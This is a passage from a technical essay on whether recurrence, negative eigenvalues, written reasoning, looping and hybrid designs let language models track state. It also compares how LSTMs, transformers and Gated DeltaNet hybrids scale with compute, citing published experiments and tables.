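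Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, found the same structure in more useful tasks, such as following variables in a Python program or coin trades between people in a story. It also appears in chess when the notation gives only the squares a piece leaves and reaches. The usual notation also names the piece, which may make the problem easier, so the difficulty can depend on how the task is written.

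### Why older recurrent networks can do it and Mamba can't

Five balls can be arranged in 120 ways. A classical recurrent network can store the current arrangement in its state and learn how each swap changes it, and the same rule then works at step 5 and step 5,000. It can do this because its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input, which also makes it slow to train. Merrill and Sabharwal call this the parallelism tradeoff and speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

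Linear RNNs carry a state and still train in parallel, but Merrill and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that Mamba, a popular linear RNN, and its predecessor S4 are also confined to TC⁰. The matrix that updates Mamba's state is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor and never mixes with the others. A product of ordinary numbers is the same in any order, so it is easy to compute in parallel but cannot represent swaps, whose order matters. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) also places Mamba in TC⁰, even when the model computes with far more precise numbers.

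The 2024 paper also tested this by training networks to combine rearrangements of five objects, with the correct arrangement given at every step. The classical recurrent network needed only one layer to reach 90% accuracy at every sequence length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 or Mamba, and often more, so S4 and Mamba were somewhat better at approximating the task even though the same bound applies to them. A linear RNN whose whole matrix could depend on the input also succeeded with one layer. Its matrices don't have to be diagonal, so their product can depend on their order.

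This linear RNN also shows that the tradeoff is milder than it first appears. A computer can still merge its updates in pairs, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and this slow growth is enough to get beyond TC⁰.

### Negative eigenvalues

Using a full matrix for every token takes a lot of computation, so designs such as DeltaNet (Gated DeltaNet without the fading factor) use matrices of a simpler form. The eigenvalues of these matrices determine whether the designs can track swaps. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses.

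The simplest case is parity, such as whether someone has pressed a light switch an odd or even number of times. Suppose each press multiplies a number in the network's state by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds a constant. The state then settles down or drifts in one direction, and after enough presses the network can no longer tell odd from even. With a factor of −1 and a constant of 1, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that, at fixed precision, a linear RNN whose matrices have only positive or zero eigenvalues can't solve parity for inputs of every length, however many layers it has.

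Cups need a swap instead of a switch. Take a state of two numbers and the key k = (1, −1)/√2, which has length 1. The original form of the update multiplies the state by

I − kkᵀ = ½ [1 1; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. This matrix replaces both numbers with their average, turning (7, 3) into (5, 5), and nothing afterwards can recover which was larger. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Doubling the second term gives

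I − 2kkᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which turns (7, 3) into (3, 7). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1. In the formula for Gated DeltaNet, this corresponds to raising βₜ from one half to 1. With five cups, the key has 1/√2 and −1/√2 in the places of the two cups to be swapped and zeros elsewhere, so a single layer can follow any sequence of swaps.

Grazzi and colleagues made this change to Mamba and DeltaNet, which required no extra computation. They trained the networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. In the scores below, 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Each score is the best of three runs. The sLSTM is a modern variant of the LSTM that keeps the nonlinear update.

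| Network | Parity | Arithmetic on remainders |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| sLSTM | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mamba, original | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, negative eigenvalues allowed | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, negative eigenvalues allowed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On sequences of swaps among five objects, the modified DeltaNet learned the task completely with one layer, while the original with five layers barely worked on sequences longer than those it had trained on. Mamba did badly with or without negative eigenvalues, as expected of a diagonal matrix. When a single token could rearrange all five objects at once, every network failed before a length of 30. Such a rearrangement can take four swaps, and DeltaNet can make only one per token. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens helped a lot. *DeltaProduct* (2025) instead multiplies several swap-like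 matrices together for each token.

Mamba-3, a later version, uses complex numbers, which can rotate a value as well as shrink it. That helps with counting in cycles, but multiplying complex numbers in a different order still gives the same result. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) therefore adds a reflection much like the swap above.

Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues, so a commercial model with recurrent layers may not be able to track state better than a transformer.

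### The opposite limit

Recurrent networks have a limit of their own that doesn't depend on any conjecture. Suppose the state holds b bits and the input is a list of n arbitrary bits, with n greater than b. There are 2ⁿ possible lists but only 2ᵇ possible states, so at least two different lists leave the network in the same state. If someone then asks for a bit where those lists differ, the network gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them. This applies to both classical and linear recurrent networks, and training can't change it. Merrill and colleagues, in the Olmo Hybrid paper, credit Jelassi and others with showing in 2024 that this memory limit restricts copying and recall.

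A transformer avoids the problem because its memory grows with the list. To find bit 36, it needs only a query that matches the key for position 36.

In real models, interference between stored entries causes problems long before the number of bits in the state becomes the limit. The state of one recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 8.8 million bits. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so the state could in theory hold around half a million arbitrary tokens.

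### A task that needs both

The two limits suggest a task that would defeat both designs. Merrill and colleagues call it state-based recall. A program contains a long list of bits and five variables, each of which holds a position in the list. The program then swaps the variables' values many times and finally asks for the bit at the position that variable a now holds:

bits = [0, 1, 0, 0, …]
a, b, c, d, e = 36, 23, 12, 2, 56
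(many swaps)
bits[a] = ?

A hybrid model can solve this in two ways. Gated DeltaNet layers can track which position a holds through the swaps, and an attention layer can then fetch the bit at that position. Or attention can fetch all five bits first, and the recurrent layer can swap those instead of the positions. Both methods work for any number of bits and swaps, and both need only one change of layer type.

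A transformer can't do the task even when the first bit is 1, all the others are 0, and the five variables start at the first five positions. The answer is then 1 exactly when a ends up with the first position, so solving the task means tracking that position through swaps among the five variables. This part of the theorem therefore relies on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different. The recurrent part doesn't need that assumption, because the task without swaps is plain recall.

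Merrill and colleagues extend the theorem to models that receive blank tokens after the input, which give them more room to compute in parallel. With enough blank tokens and an idealised form of attention, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, whereas a hybrid can solve every problem in NC¹, including working out whether a long formula of ANDs and ORs is true.

They then trained small networks with four layers on code snippets like the one above. The hybrid had three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 256 new examples:

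| Task | Guessing | Transformer | Linear RNN | Linear RNN, no negative eigenvalues | Hybrid | Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, 8 updates | about 20 | 28 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 32 updates | about 20 | 23 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| State tracking, 128 updates | about 20 | 23 | 100 | 22 | 100 | 36 |
| Recall, 32 bits | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
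| Recall, 128 bits | 50 | 96 | 68 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| State-based recall, 32 bits and swaps | 50 | 74 | 100 | 64 | 100 | 69 |
| State-based recall, 128 bits and swaps | 50 | 54 | 64 | 57 | 100 | 57 |

The results closely match the theory. Removing negative eigenvalues barely affected recall, but it ruined the hybrid's performance on the longest tasks involving swaps.

However, these are the best runs from a search over training settings, so they show what each design can learn rather than what it usually learns. The researchers chose the run with the highest accuracy at the hardest setting. On state tracking, the transformer did no better than chance at that setting, so which of its runs they chose must have been partly luck, and another might have done better on short sequences. The training data also included lines that revealed some of the variables' values, which real programs seldom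 do.

### Real inputs are finite

The proof about transformers concerns inputs of unlimited length, and for any particular length the number of layers needed may be quite small. A network can follow 128 swaps in seven rounds by repeatedly merging them in pairs, as a linear RNN does with its updates. Each merge requires only a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 combinations. If a transformer did one round per layer, 32 layers would be enough for 2³² swaps, or more than four billion. People give these models far shorter inputs, so the theorem alone is no reason to expect a large transformer to fail on a realistic number of swaps.

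Shortcuts can also work at limited lengths. According to Grazzi and colleagues, Bingbin Liu and co-authors showed in 2023 that transformers can learn shortcuts for many simpler state-tracking problems, those more like the three-cup problem than the five-cup one. But the shortcuts didn't carry over to other lengths and did badly on unfamiliar kinds of input. A model that has learned a shortcut may pass every test at the usual length and then fail on a longer program.

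Supporters of recurrent networks can also overstate the importance of a theorem that a classical recurrent network with unlimited precision is Turing complete, meaning that it can run any computer program given the right weights and enough steps. The proof stores the program's entire memory in the digits of a number. To add a bit b to the front of a binary fraction x, the network computes (x + b)/2, and to read the bit back, it doubles the result and checks whether it is at least 1. A 16-bit number has room for at most 16 such bits. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that theorists have also proved transformers Turing complete by assuming infinite precision, so the property doesn't favour either design. A recurrent network with fixed precision and a fixed state isn't Turing complete, but strictly speaking, neither is a laptop, because its memory is also finite.

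### What training finds

Several of the failures above occurred well inside the limits that theorists have proved. The small transformer in the Olmo Hybrid experiments got only 51% right after four updates, which a theorem about unlimited length can't explain, because there are just 10,000 possible sequences of four swaps among five variables. The linear RNN had enough memory for the 128 bits it struggled with, since each of its layers stored more than 16,000 numbers. The transformer in Grazzi's test scored barely above guessing on parity, even though parity is in TC⁰.

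In their 2024 experiments, Merrill and colleagues also tested a task that TC⁰ circuits can solve. It had the same number of arrangements as their five-object task, and the order of the changes still mattered. Transformers, S4 and Mamba still needed more layers for longer sequences. The researchers offered two explanations and didn't choose between them. TC⁰ is only an upper limit on what these networks can express, so they may be unable to express the solution, or they may be able to express it but have difficulty learning it.

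The hybrid can express state-based recall at any length, but it doesn't always learn to do so. Every architecture failed on that task at a learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) of 0.001, and the researchers had to lower the rate and start with short sequences.

Theorists disagree about whether more expressivity should help on ordinary text. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested in 2022 that the transformer's limits might be useful because they reduce the number of wrong solutions that training could reach, but they had no evidence for this. The Olmo Hybrid paper argues for making an architecture as expressive as possible, as long as it still trains well and in parallel, because training seems to lead to simple solutions anyway. In Grazzi's experiments with language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, allowing negative eigenvalues made predictions on general text very slightly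 worse, but it improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics, where one would expect state tracking to matter most.

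## Do written reasoning, tools and added recurrence remove the limits?

The proof that a transformer can't follow five cups through any number of swaps assumes the transformer answers in a single pass. Most leading models now write intermediate steps first, and many can run programs and save files, so the proof doesn't cover the systems people use. Theorists have worked out what writing and tools add to both transformers and recurrent networks. Other researchers consider written reasoning a wasteful substitute for recurrence and are trying to build recurrence into the transformer instead.

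### What writing adds

Suppose a transformer writes down the arrangement of the balls after every swap. It starts from ABCDE, and the first swap exchanges cups 1 and 3, so it writes CBADE. After the second swap it writes CBEDA, and after the third, CDEBA. Each line depends only on the previous line and the latest swap. This takes the same small amount of work every time, so a fixed number of layers is enough for three swaps or three thousand. The model outputs each arrangement as text from its top layer and takes it back in at the bottom, so every layer can work on it again.

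Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps. The answer depends on how many tokens the model may write for an input of length n:

| Written tokens | What the transformer can solve | Tokens for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | 0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with memory proportional to log n | About 10 |
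| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the five cups | About 1,000 |
| About n² | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | About 1 million |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | A billion for n³ |

They couldn't name a problem that a logarithmic number of tokens helps solve, so ten tokens of notes may not help with a thousand swaps. The number of tokens in the last row removes the fixed-depth limit in principle, but they say running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

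Their proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find out what a cell of the tape now contains, attention has to locate the last step that wrote to it. The transformer computes cell numbers as averages over the text so far, so cell x appears as x/i at position i, and the same cell looks different at different positions. The proof gets around this by combining x/i with 1/i and rescaling, which cancels i. Comparing cells q and k then gives a score of

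(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

which equals 1 only when q = k. For cells 100 and 101, however, the score is within five billionths of 1. The idealised attention in the proof always picks the higher score, but 16-bit numbers couldn't tell these two apart. A real model would need another way to find its notes, and training would have to discover it.

### Why recurrent networks gain less

A recurrent network can write too, but it can use what it wrote earlier only through its state. Wen, Dang and Lyu proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (2024) that writing lets a recurrent network of fixed size solve more problems, if a standard conjecture holds, but doesn't remove the limit on recall. Everything the network writes after reading a list depends on its state and the question, so writing can't recover a detail that the state has lost.

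Tasks that don't look like recall can have the same problem. For example, a map might have two hub towns and many villages, each with a road to one hub. The last line of the input adds a road between two villages. If they belong to different hubs, the new road connects the whole map, with exactly one route between any two places. If they belong to the same hub, the road creates a loop and leaves the two halves separate. To tell these cases apart, a network must store the hub of every village, because the last line could join any two. A transformer can solve the task by writing out a tour of the map.

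Wen and colleagues trained small Mamba and transformer models, with up to 2 million parameters, on maps of 16, 32 and 64 places. Neither learned the task without written reasoning. With it, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the maps grew, and the transformer was always more accurate. Mamba matched the transformer's accuracy when one attention layer was added to its end.

They also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer. As they raised the number of paragraphs from two to eight, Mamba lost the most accuracy. When the two useful paragraphs always came last, every model's accuracy stayed stable, so the difficulty was finding the paragraphs rather than the length of the text.

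In theory, writing also removes the recurrent network's advantage with the cups. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes can imitate any recurrent network of fixed size, gate by gate. This takes at least one written token for every gate in the circuit that computes an update. One recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has more than half a million numbers in its state, so imitating it this way would take over half a million written tokens for each token it reads. That would be impractical, although a task like the cups needs only a tiny state.

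### Which tools help

*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what tools add to a recurrent network whose state has a fixed number of bits. A tool with a fixed number of internal states, such as a simple calculator with one memory key, adds only its own memory. If the tool has 1,024 states, the network could do the same job alone with about ten more bits.

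A network of fixed size can run any computer program if it has a tape of unlimited length and can read a cell, write to it and move one cell left or right. For instance, a network without a tape needs at least 2ⁿ internal states to compare two strings of n bits, but a single small network with a tape can compare them for every n. Those 2ⁿ states require only n bits of memory, enough to store the first string. Zubić and colleagues point out that the network still needs this memory, but the tape holds it outside the network. They don't show that a network would learn to use the tape, or use it quickly.

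A coding agent that can save and reopen files has something close to such a tape, whatever its architecture. Wen and colleagues proved that a recurrent network that writes out its reasoning can solve every problem in P if it also has a command to search its input and notes for patterns, or one attention layer.

### The case against thinking in words

Mozer and colleagues object to written reasoning because it takes extra computation and because they consider it a "cop out" for everyday inferences. They say it is fine to talk yourself through a calculus problem but odd to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

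They attribute the need for written reasoning to the direction in which information moves through a transformer. A layer can use results only from the layers below it, at the current position or earlier ones. If a transformer works out the state of a story in layer 10, it can combine that state with the next event in layer 11 at the earliest, and with the event after that in layer 12. Each update moves the state at least one layer higher until it reaches the top, and the layers below it can't use it.

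In one of their examples, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about his shoes, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice for a river bank. When asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it switched to the financial meaning without saying so and answered that this was highly likely. Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun had earlier looked for the cause of such errors in Gemma2-9B. They found that "bank" was still ambiguous in the lower layers, and only deeper layers settled on the river meaning. The lower layers therefore processed later words without that information, and "bank" next to "cash machine" suggested money.

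In another example, the user tries to guess a number between 1 and 100 chosen by the model. Gemini 3 in its fast mode answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. In its thinking mode, it wrote down 42 and correctly answered "lower" to 60, but it answered "lower" again when the user guessed 42.

Mozer and colleagues note that newer, more powerful models are much less likely to make the mistake about the bank, and that developers may have trained other models to handle the guessing game. They still think the bank example exposes a fundamental limitation of the architecture. The guessing game played in thinking mode is poor evidence for such a limitation, because the number 42 was in text the model could read. The model needed only one lookup, which attention is good at, so running out of layers can't explain the mistake.

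### Is the workaround good enough?

Mozer and colleagues themselves explain why transformers do so well despite this. A model that can reread everything often doesn't need a running state. For example, it can look up information from much earlier. The difficulty of retaining such information largely motivated the LSTM. A transformer can also split a state into parts, such as the locations of two people, and update each part separately.

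Rereading also lets a model recover details whose importance becomes clear only later. In *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent joining a coding project. The agent may misunderstand a piece of code until it sees how a much later file uses it. A network that compressed the early code into a small state might already have discarded the details it now needs. But Yang and colleagues also argue that this kind of understanding takes sequential computation, which they want models to do by writing hidden notes as they read.

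Such notes can take a lot of computation and memory. Writing the full arrangement after each of 1,000 swaps takes about 5,000 tokens, and each token needs its own pass through the model. Full attention in a model like Olmo stores 16 KiB per token in each layer, so the notes would occupy 78 MiB per layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer would track the same cups in a state of about 1 MiB while reading the input, with no extra passes.

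This argument is about price, so it doesn't refute the view that transformers with written reasoning and tools can become transformative. But price could decide whether they do so by one of Karnofsky's routes, which requires AI to do most of the world's work at roughly the cost of employing people. The price of a few thousand extra tokens hardly matters for well-paid work, but it might matter for a household robot that has to keep track of a moving child all day.

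### Looped transformers

The most popular way to add recurrence is to run the same layers several times before producing a token. This makes the network deeper without adding weights. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two such models, called Ouro, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both go through their layers four times. Here is how the larger one compares with an ordinary transformer of three times its size, before either had specialised training in reasoning:

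| Test | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro makes four passes through its 2.6 billion parameters, which takes about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so it is smaller than Qwen3 8B but takes no less computation to run. It was trained on far less text, 7.7 trillion tokens against 36 trillion, and by a rough count its training took less than a third as much computation. However, its later training stages included a lot of mathematics and worked solutions, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looping. With reasoning training added, Qwen3 8B scored 67% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics contest, and Ouro scored 50%.

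Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran a controlled test. They trained 116 models, all with 20 layers' worth of computation per token, in which a middle block of layers ran once, twice, four times or eight times. More loops meant fewer distinct layers. They then fitted a formula for the size of ordinary transformer that would do equally well on the same amount of text:

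effective parameters = (parameters used once) + r^0.46 × (parameters in the loop)

Here r is the number of loops. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a layer helps as much as adding a new one, and 0 would mean that repetition adds nothing. At 0.46, four loops make the looped weights about 1.9 times as valuable but use four times as much compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters matched an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The gap persisted in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest original runs. Adding several parallel channels between the loops raised the exponent to 0.65, so better designs may narrow the gap.

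*Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that loss falls at roughly the same rate for looped and ordinary models as compute grows, but that plain looped models have higher loss throughout. If so, scale alone won't make them match ordinary models.

These results measure average loss on text, which may understate the benefits of looping. In small synthetic experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts. Schwethelm and colleagues cite other comparisons at equal compute in which looped models did worse than ordinary models on knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning.

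Even so, Mozer and colleagues argue that looping can't track a changing state indefinitely. All positions go through the loops in parallel, so the model still has to compute the state after each event in a higher layer than the state before it, and it eventually runs out of layers. Looping gives Ouro's larger model 192 layers instead of 48, so it can track more events before that happens. More loops would extend this further, but when Zhu and colleagues began training with eight, the loss became unstable and they had to cut back to four.

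### Thoughts without words, and recurrence in blocks

Latent reasoning sends information back to the bottom of the model without turning it into words. In Coconut (Hao and others, 2025), the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, instead of choosing a token. One token from Ouro's vocabulary of 49,152 carries at most 16 bits, while a list of 2,048 numbers, the width of Ouro's layers, can hold about 33,000 bits at ordinary precision. However, people supervising the model can't simply read this reasoning. Mozer and colleagues say that some models of this kind can track state and others can't. They group Jolicoeur-Martineau's work on reasoning with tiny recursive networks with these models.

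Blockwise recurrence is a compromise in which the model reads each block of text in parallel, like an ordinary transformer, then passes a summary to the next block. The model can carry state across any number of blocks, but the usual depth limit applies within each one. Mozer and colleagues suggest making each block a natural unit, such as a sentence.

Every design that lets the state continue indefinitely, whatever the rule for updating it, gives up some parallel training. The table shows the cost of training on a given text of 32,768 tokens:

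| Design | Passes that must happen in sequence | Can it track a changing state indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1 | Only by writing it out |
| Transformer with four loops | 4 | Only by writing it out |
| DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues | 1, with 15 rounds of merging per layer | For some kinds of state, including the cups |
| Blockwise recurrence, 512 tokens per block | 64 | Yes, from block to block |
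| Full recurrence from top to bottom | 32,768 | Yes |

Written reasoning has the advantage that a transformer can learn from every step of a worked solution in its training text at once, because the steps are already there. Latent thoughts have to be computed in order, since each one depends on the one before it.

### Does reinforcement learning change the trade?

In reinforcement learning, a transformer, like a recurrent network, has to generate its attempt one token at a time before the attempt can be scored. Processing training text in parallel gives transformers a large advantage over recurrent designs, but that advantage shrinks as reinforcement learning makes up a larger share of training.

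Suppose full recurrence made training on existing text ten times slower but left reinforcement learning as fast as before. If reinforcement learning took up a tenth of a transformer's training time, adding recurrence would make the whole run 9.1 times as long. If it took up half, the run would be 5.5 times as long, and if it took up nine-tenths, 1.9 times. These figures understate the slowdown, because recurrence would slow reinforcement learning too. Once an attempt is finished, a transformer can calculate the corrections for all its tokens together, while a recurrent network has to work back through them in order. More reinforcement learning weakens the case for attention-only designs, but would overturn it only if reinforcement learning dominated training.

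Developers might avoid the choice by training an ordinary transformer on text first and adding recurrence afterwards, as Mozer and colleagues propose. They point out that researchers have added loops to trained transformers with a little extra training, and sometimes none.

Reinforcement learning on recurrent designs has its own difficulties, though. Zhu and colleagues tried it on Ouro and got no significant improvement. One obstacle was that fast text-generation software requires every token to take the same route through the network, while Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens. Fixing the number of loops at four didn't help either, perhaps because such small models had little left to gain.

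*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports more success from rewarding the intermediate loops as well as the final answer. Trained this way, Ouro's larger model scored 26.7% on the 2026 AIME, against 3.3% for Qwen3 4B with ordinary reinforcement learning, while using 2.6 times as much computation per token. That baseline looks weak, because Zhu and colleagues measured Qwen3 4B at 51% on the previous year's contest. The 3.3% score probably reflects the training or test conditions more than the architecture.

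### When does it stop being a transformer?

Zhu and colleagues describe Ouro as a standard transformer whose layers run repeatedly. That is reasonable if a transformer is defined by its components, since every position in Ouro still attends to all earlier ones. A transformer with blockwise recurrence or latent thoughts would usually qualify under that definition too. If a transformer must instead be able to process a whole training text in parallel, Ouro still qualifies but a blockwise model doesn't.

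If the first transformative system is a stack of attention layers that passes a state from one block of text to the next, people could describe that same system in three ways. Someone who defines transformers by their parts would say that transformers were enough. Altman could say that he had won his bet on a new architecture, and Mozer and colleagues could say that recurrence was the missing ingredient, as they had argued.

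To test whether a system needs its recurrence, developers could train a version without it, using the same total compute, and let that version write as much reasoning as its budget allowed. If it could do the same work, attention with written reasoning would be enough. For simple loops, results from Schwethelm and colleagues suggest that the ordinary transformer would have slightly lower loss. Nobody has published such a comparison for a blockwise or latent-reasoning model close to the size of the leading systems.

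## Does the architecture change how fast performance grows with compute?

At equal compute, looped transformers have had slightly higher loss than ordinary ones, while some recurrent designs have had slightly lower loss. How much such a gap matters for transformative AI depends on how it changes as compute budgets grow. If a better architecture saves the same share of compute at every scale, developers who ignore it will reach any given level of performance a little later. If that share keeps growing, the worse architecture could become too expensive to train long before it produced transformative AI.

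### What a scaling law measures

To find out, researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fit a formula to the results. The usual one, from DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. The coefficients A and B determine how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

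Merrill and colleagues fitted this formula to transformers as part of the Olmo Hybrid project. For Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, it gives about 1.65 for E, 0.36 for the size term and 0.16 for the data term. The total of 2.17 matches the loss they measured. Because β is only 0.21, doubling the data would shrink the data term by about 14% and lower the loss by 0.02.

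Suppose a new architecture has a lower coefficient, B′, and everything else stays the same. It reaches the same loss with fewer tokens, D′, and

D/D′ = (B/B′)^(1/β)

The amount of data doesn't appear on the right, so the saving is the same factor for a small model and an enormous one.

The advantage from a better exponent grows with compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6ND. When α and β are equal, it is best to increase N and D at the same rate as the budget grows, and the loss above E then falls as compute to the power −α/2. Suppose two architectures do equally well at some budget, but one has a compute exponent of 0.11 and the other 0.10. If developers give the first a million times more compute, the second needs about four million times more to match it. After another factor of a million for the first, the second needs about 16 times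 as much compute as the first. Given enough scale, a small difference in exponents can therefore outweigh a large difference in coefficients.

### The LSTM fell further behind

A group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan compared LSTMs with transformers in 2020. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers did, but they stopped benefiting from more context after roughly a hundred tokens, while the transformers kept improving.

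Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with compute. They trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million on web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

They took E to be 1.9 for both designs and found that the remaining loss fell as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. At those rates, halving the remaining loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. When the researchers undid four of the smaller improvements made to transformers since 2017, including the newer position codes, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089.

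If these trends continued, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, the budget the researchers use for 2023, would do only as well as an early-style transformer trained with 1/352 as many. But by a rough count, this budget is 100,000 times that of their largest runs, and a small error in an exponent grows when the trends are extrapolated that far. The researchers estimated that all the changes they studied, including the move away from LSTMs, had made training 3,360 times more efficient by 2023. Varying the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction gave estimates from 485 to 35,860 times.

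The LSTMs were also weak recurrent networks. They had one layer, and training sent corrections back through at most 32 tokens, so they had little chance to learn how a word depends on anything further back. The researchers chose one layer because two did worse in their tests. They acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs may exist, since hardly anyone has looked for them. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably helped the LSTMs by giving them less to remember.

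A smaller exponent is also hard to distinguish from a higher floor. If an LSTM could never get below a loss of, say, 2.5, its curve would flatten early, and subtracting a floor of 1.9 would make that look like a smaller exponent. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floors separately and got about 1.9 each time, but even their best models had about twice that loss, so the runs provide little information about the floor. Either explanation would be bad for LSTMs, but only a higher floor would set a limit that no amount of compute could overcome.

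An architecture whose advantage grows with scale could do no better than a transformer in a small experiment, or even do worse, and still outperform it with a thousand times the compute. This supports the view that a successor to the transformer could still be found, since researchers may have already tried one and given up on it, but it doesn't show that one exists.

The result also affects forecasts that extrapolate from past improvements in training methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if you compare ever larger transformers with LSTMs, the efficiency of AI methods seems to grow by about 63% a year, even if the transformer never changes. If you compare them with an ordinary transformer instead, the growth is zero. So part of what looks like steady invention may be a single change of architecture that became more valuable as companies spent more.

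### Hybrids save a roughly constant share

The best-controlled comparison with modern recurrent layers comes from Merrill and colleagues. They trained a transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters. At each size they measured the loss at five amounts of data, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, which gave 35 results for each architecture. The text, the training settings, the width and the number of layers were the same. They then used the fitted curves to predict the loss at larger budgets:

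| Training compute (operations) | Transformer loss | Hybrid loss | 95% interval for the difference | Compute a transformer needs to match the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 | 1.7 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.12 | 3.04 | −0.11 to −0.05 | 1.6 times |
| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 | 1.7 times |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 | 1.7 times |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 | 1.7 times |
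| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 | 1.7 times |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the transformer's fitted curve and the rounded losses. The difference in loss shrinks from 0.11 to 0.03, but all losses are getting closer to the floor, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the architectures are converging. The hybrid's advantage in compute stays about the same, as it would with a better coefficient and an unchanged exponent. However, the interval includes zero from 10²¹ operations upwards, so the runs don't establish that the advantage lasts at the budgets that matter most.

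The fitted exponents were 0.25 for model size and 0.21 for data in the transformer, and 0.23 and 0.22 in the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues call the two architectures' exponents statistically indistinguishable, but the 95% interval for the transformer's size exponent runs from 0.14 to 0.34, so the study could have missed a real difference.

To compare the coefficients more precisely, the researchers set every exponent to 0.22 and fitted the rest again. B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that didn't overlap. If the other terms are equal, the saving in tokens is

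(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

so the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text. A 12% lower coefficient saves this much because the loss falls so slowly as data increases.

The other terms aren't quite equal, though. In the same fit, E, the loss floor, is about 0.03 lower for the transformer, although the intervals overlap. With all the fitted values included, the predicted loss at 7 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens is about 2.15 for either architecture, so the hybrid's advantage has disappeared by that point. But when the researchers left the exponents free, E was lower for the hybrid. Runs of up to a billion parameters evidently aren't enough to determine which architecture has the lower floor.
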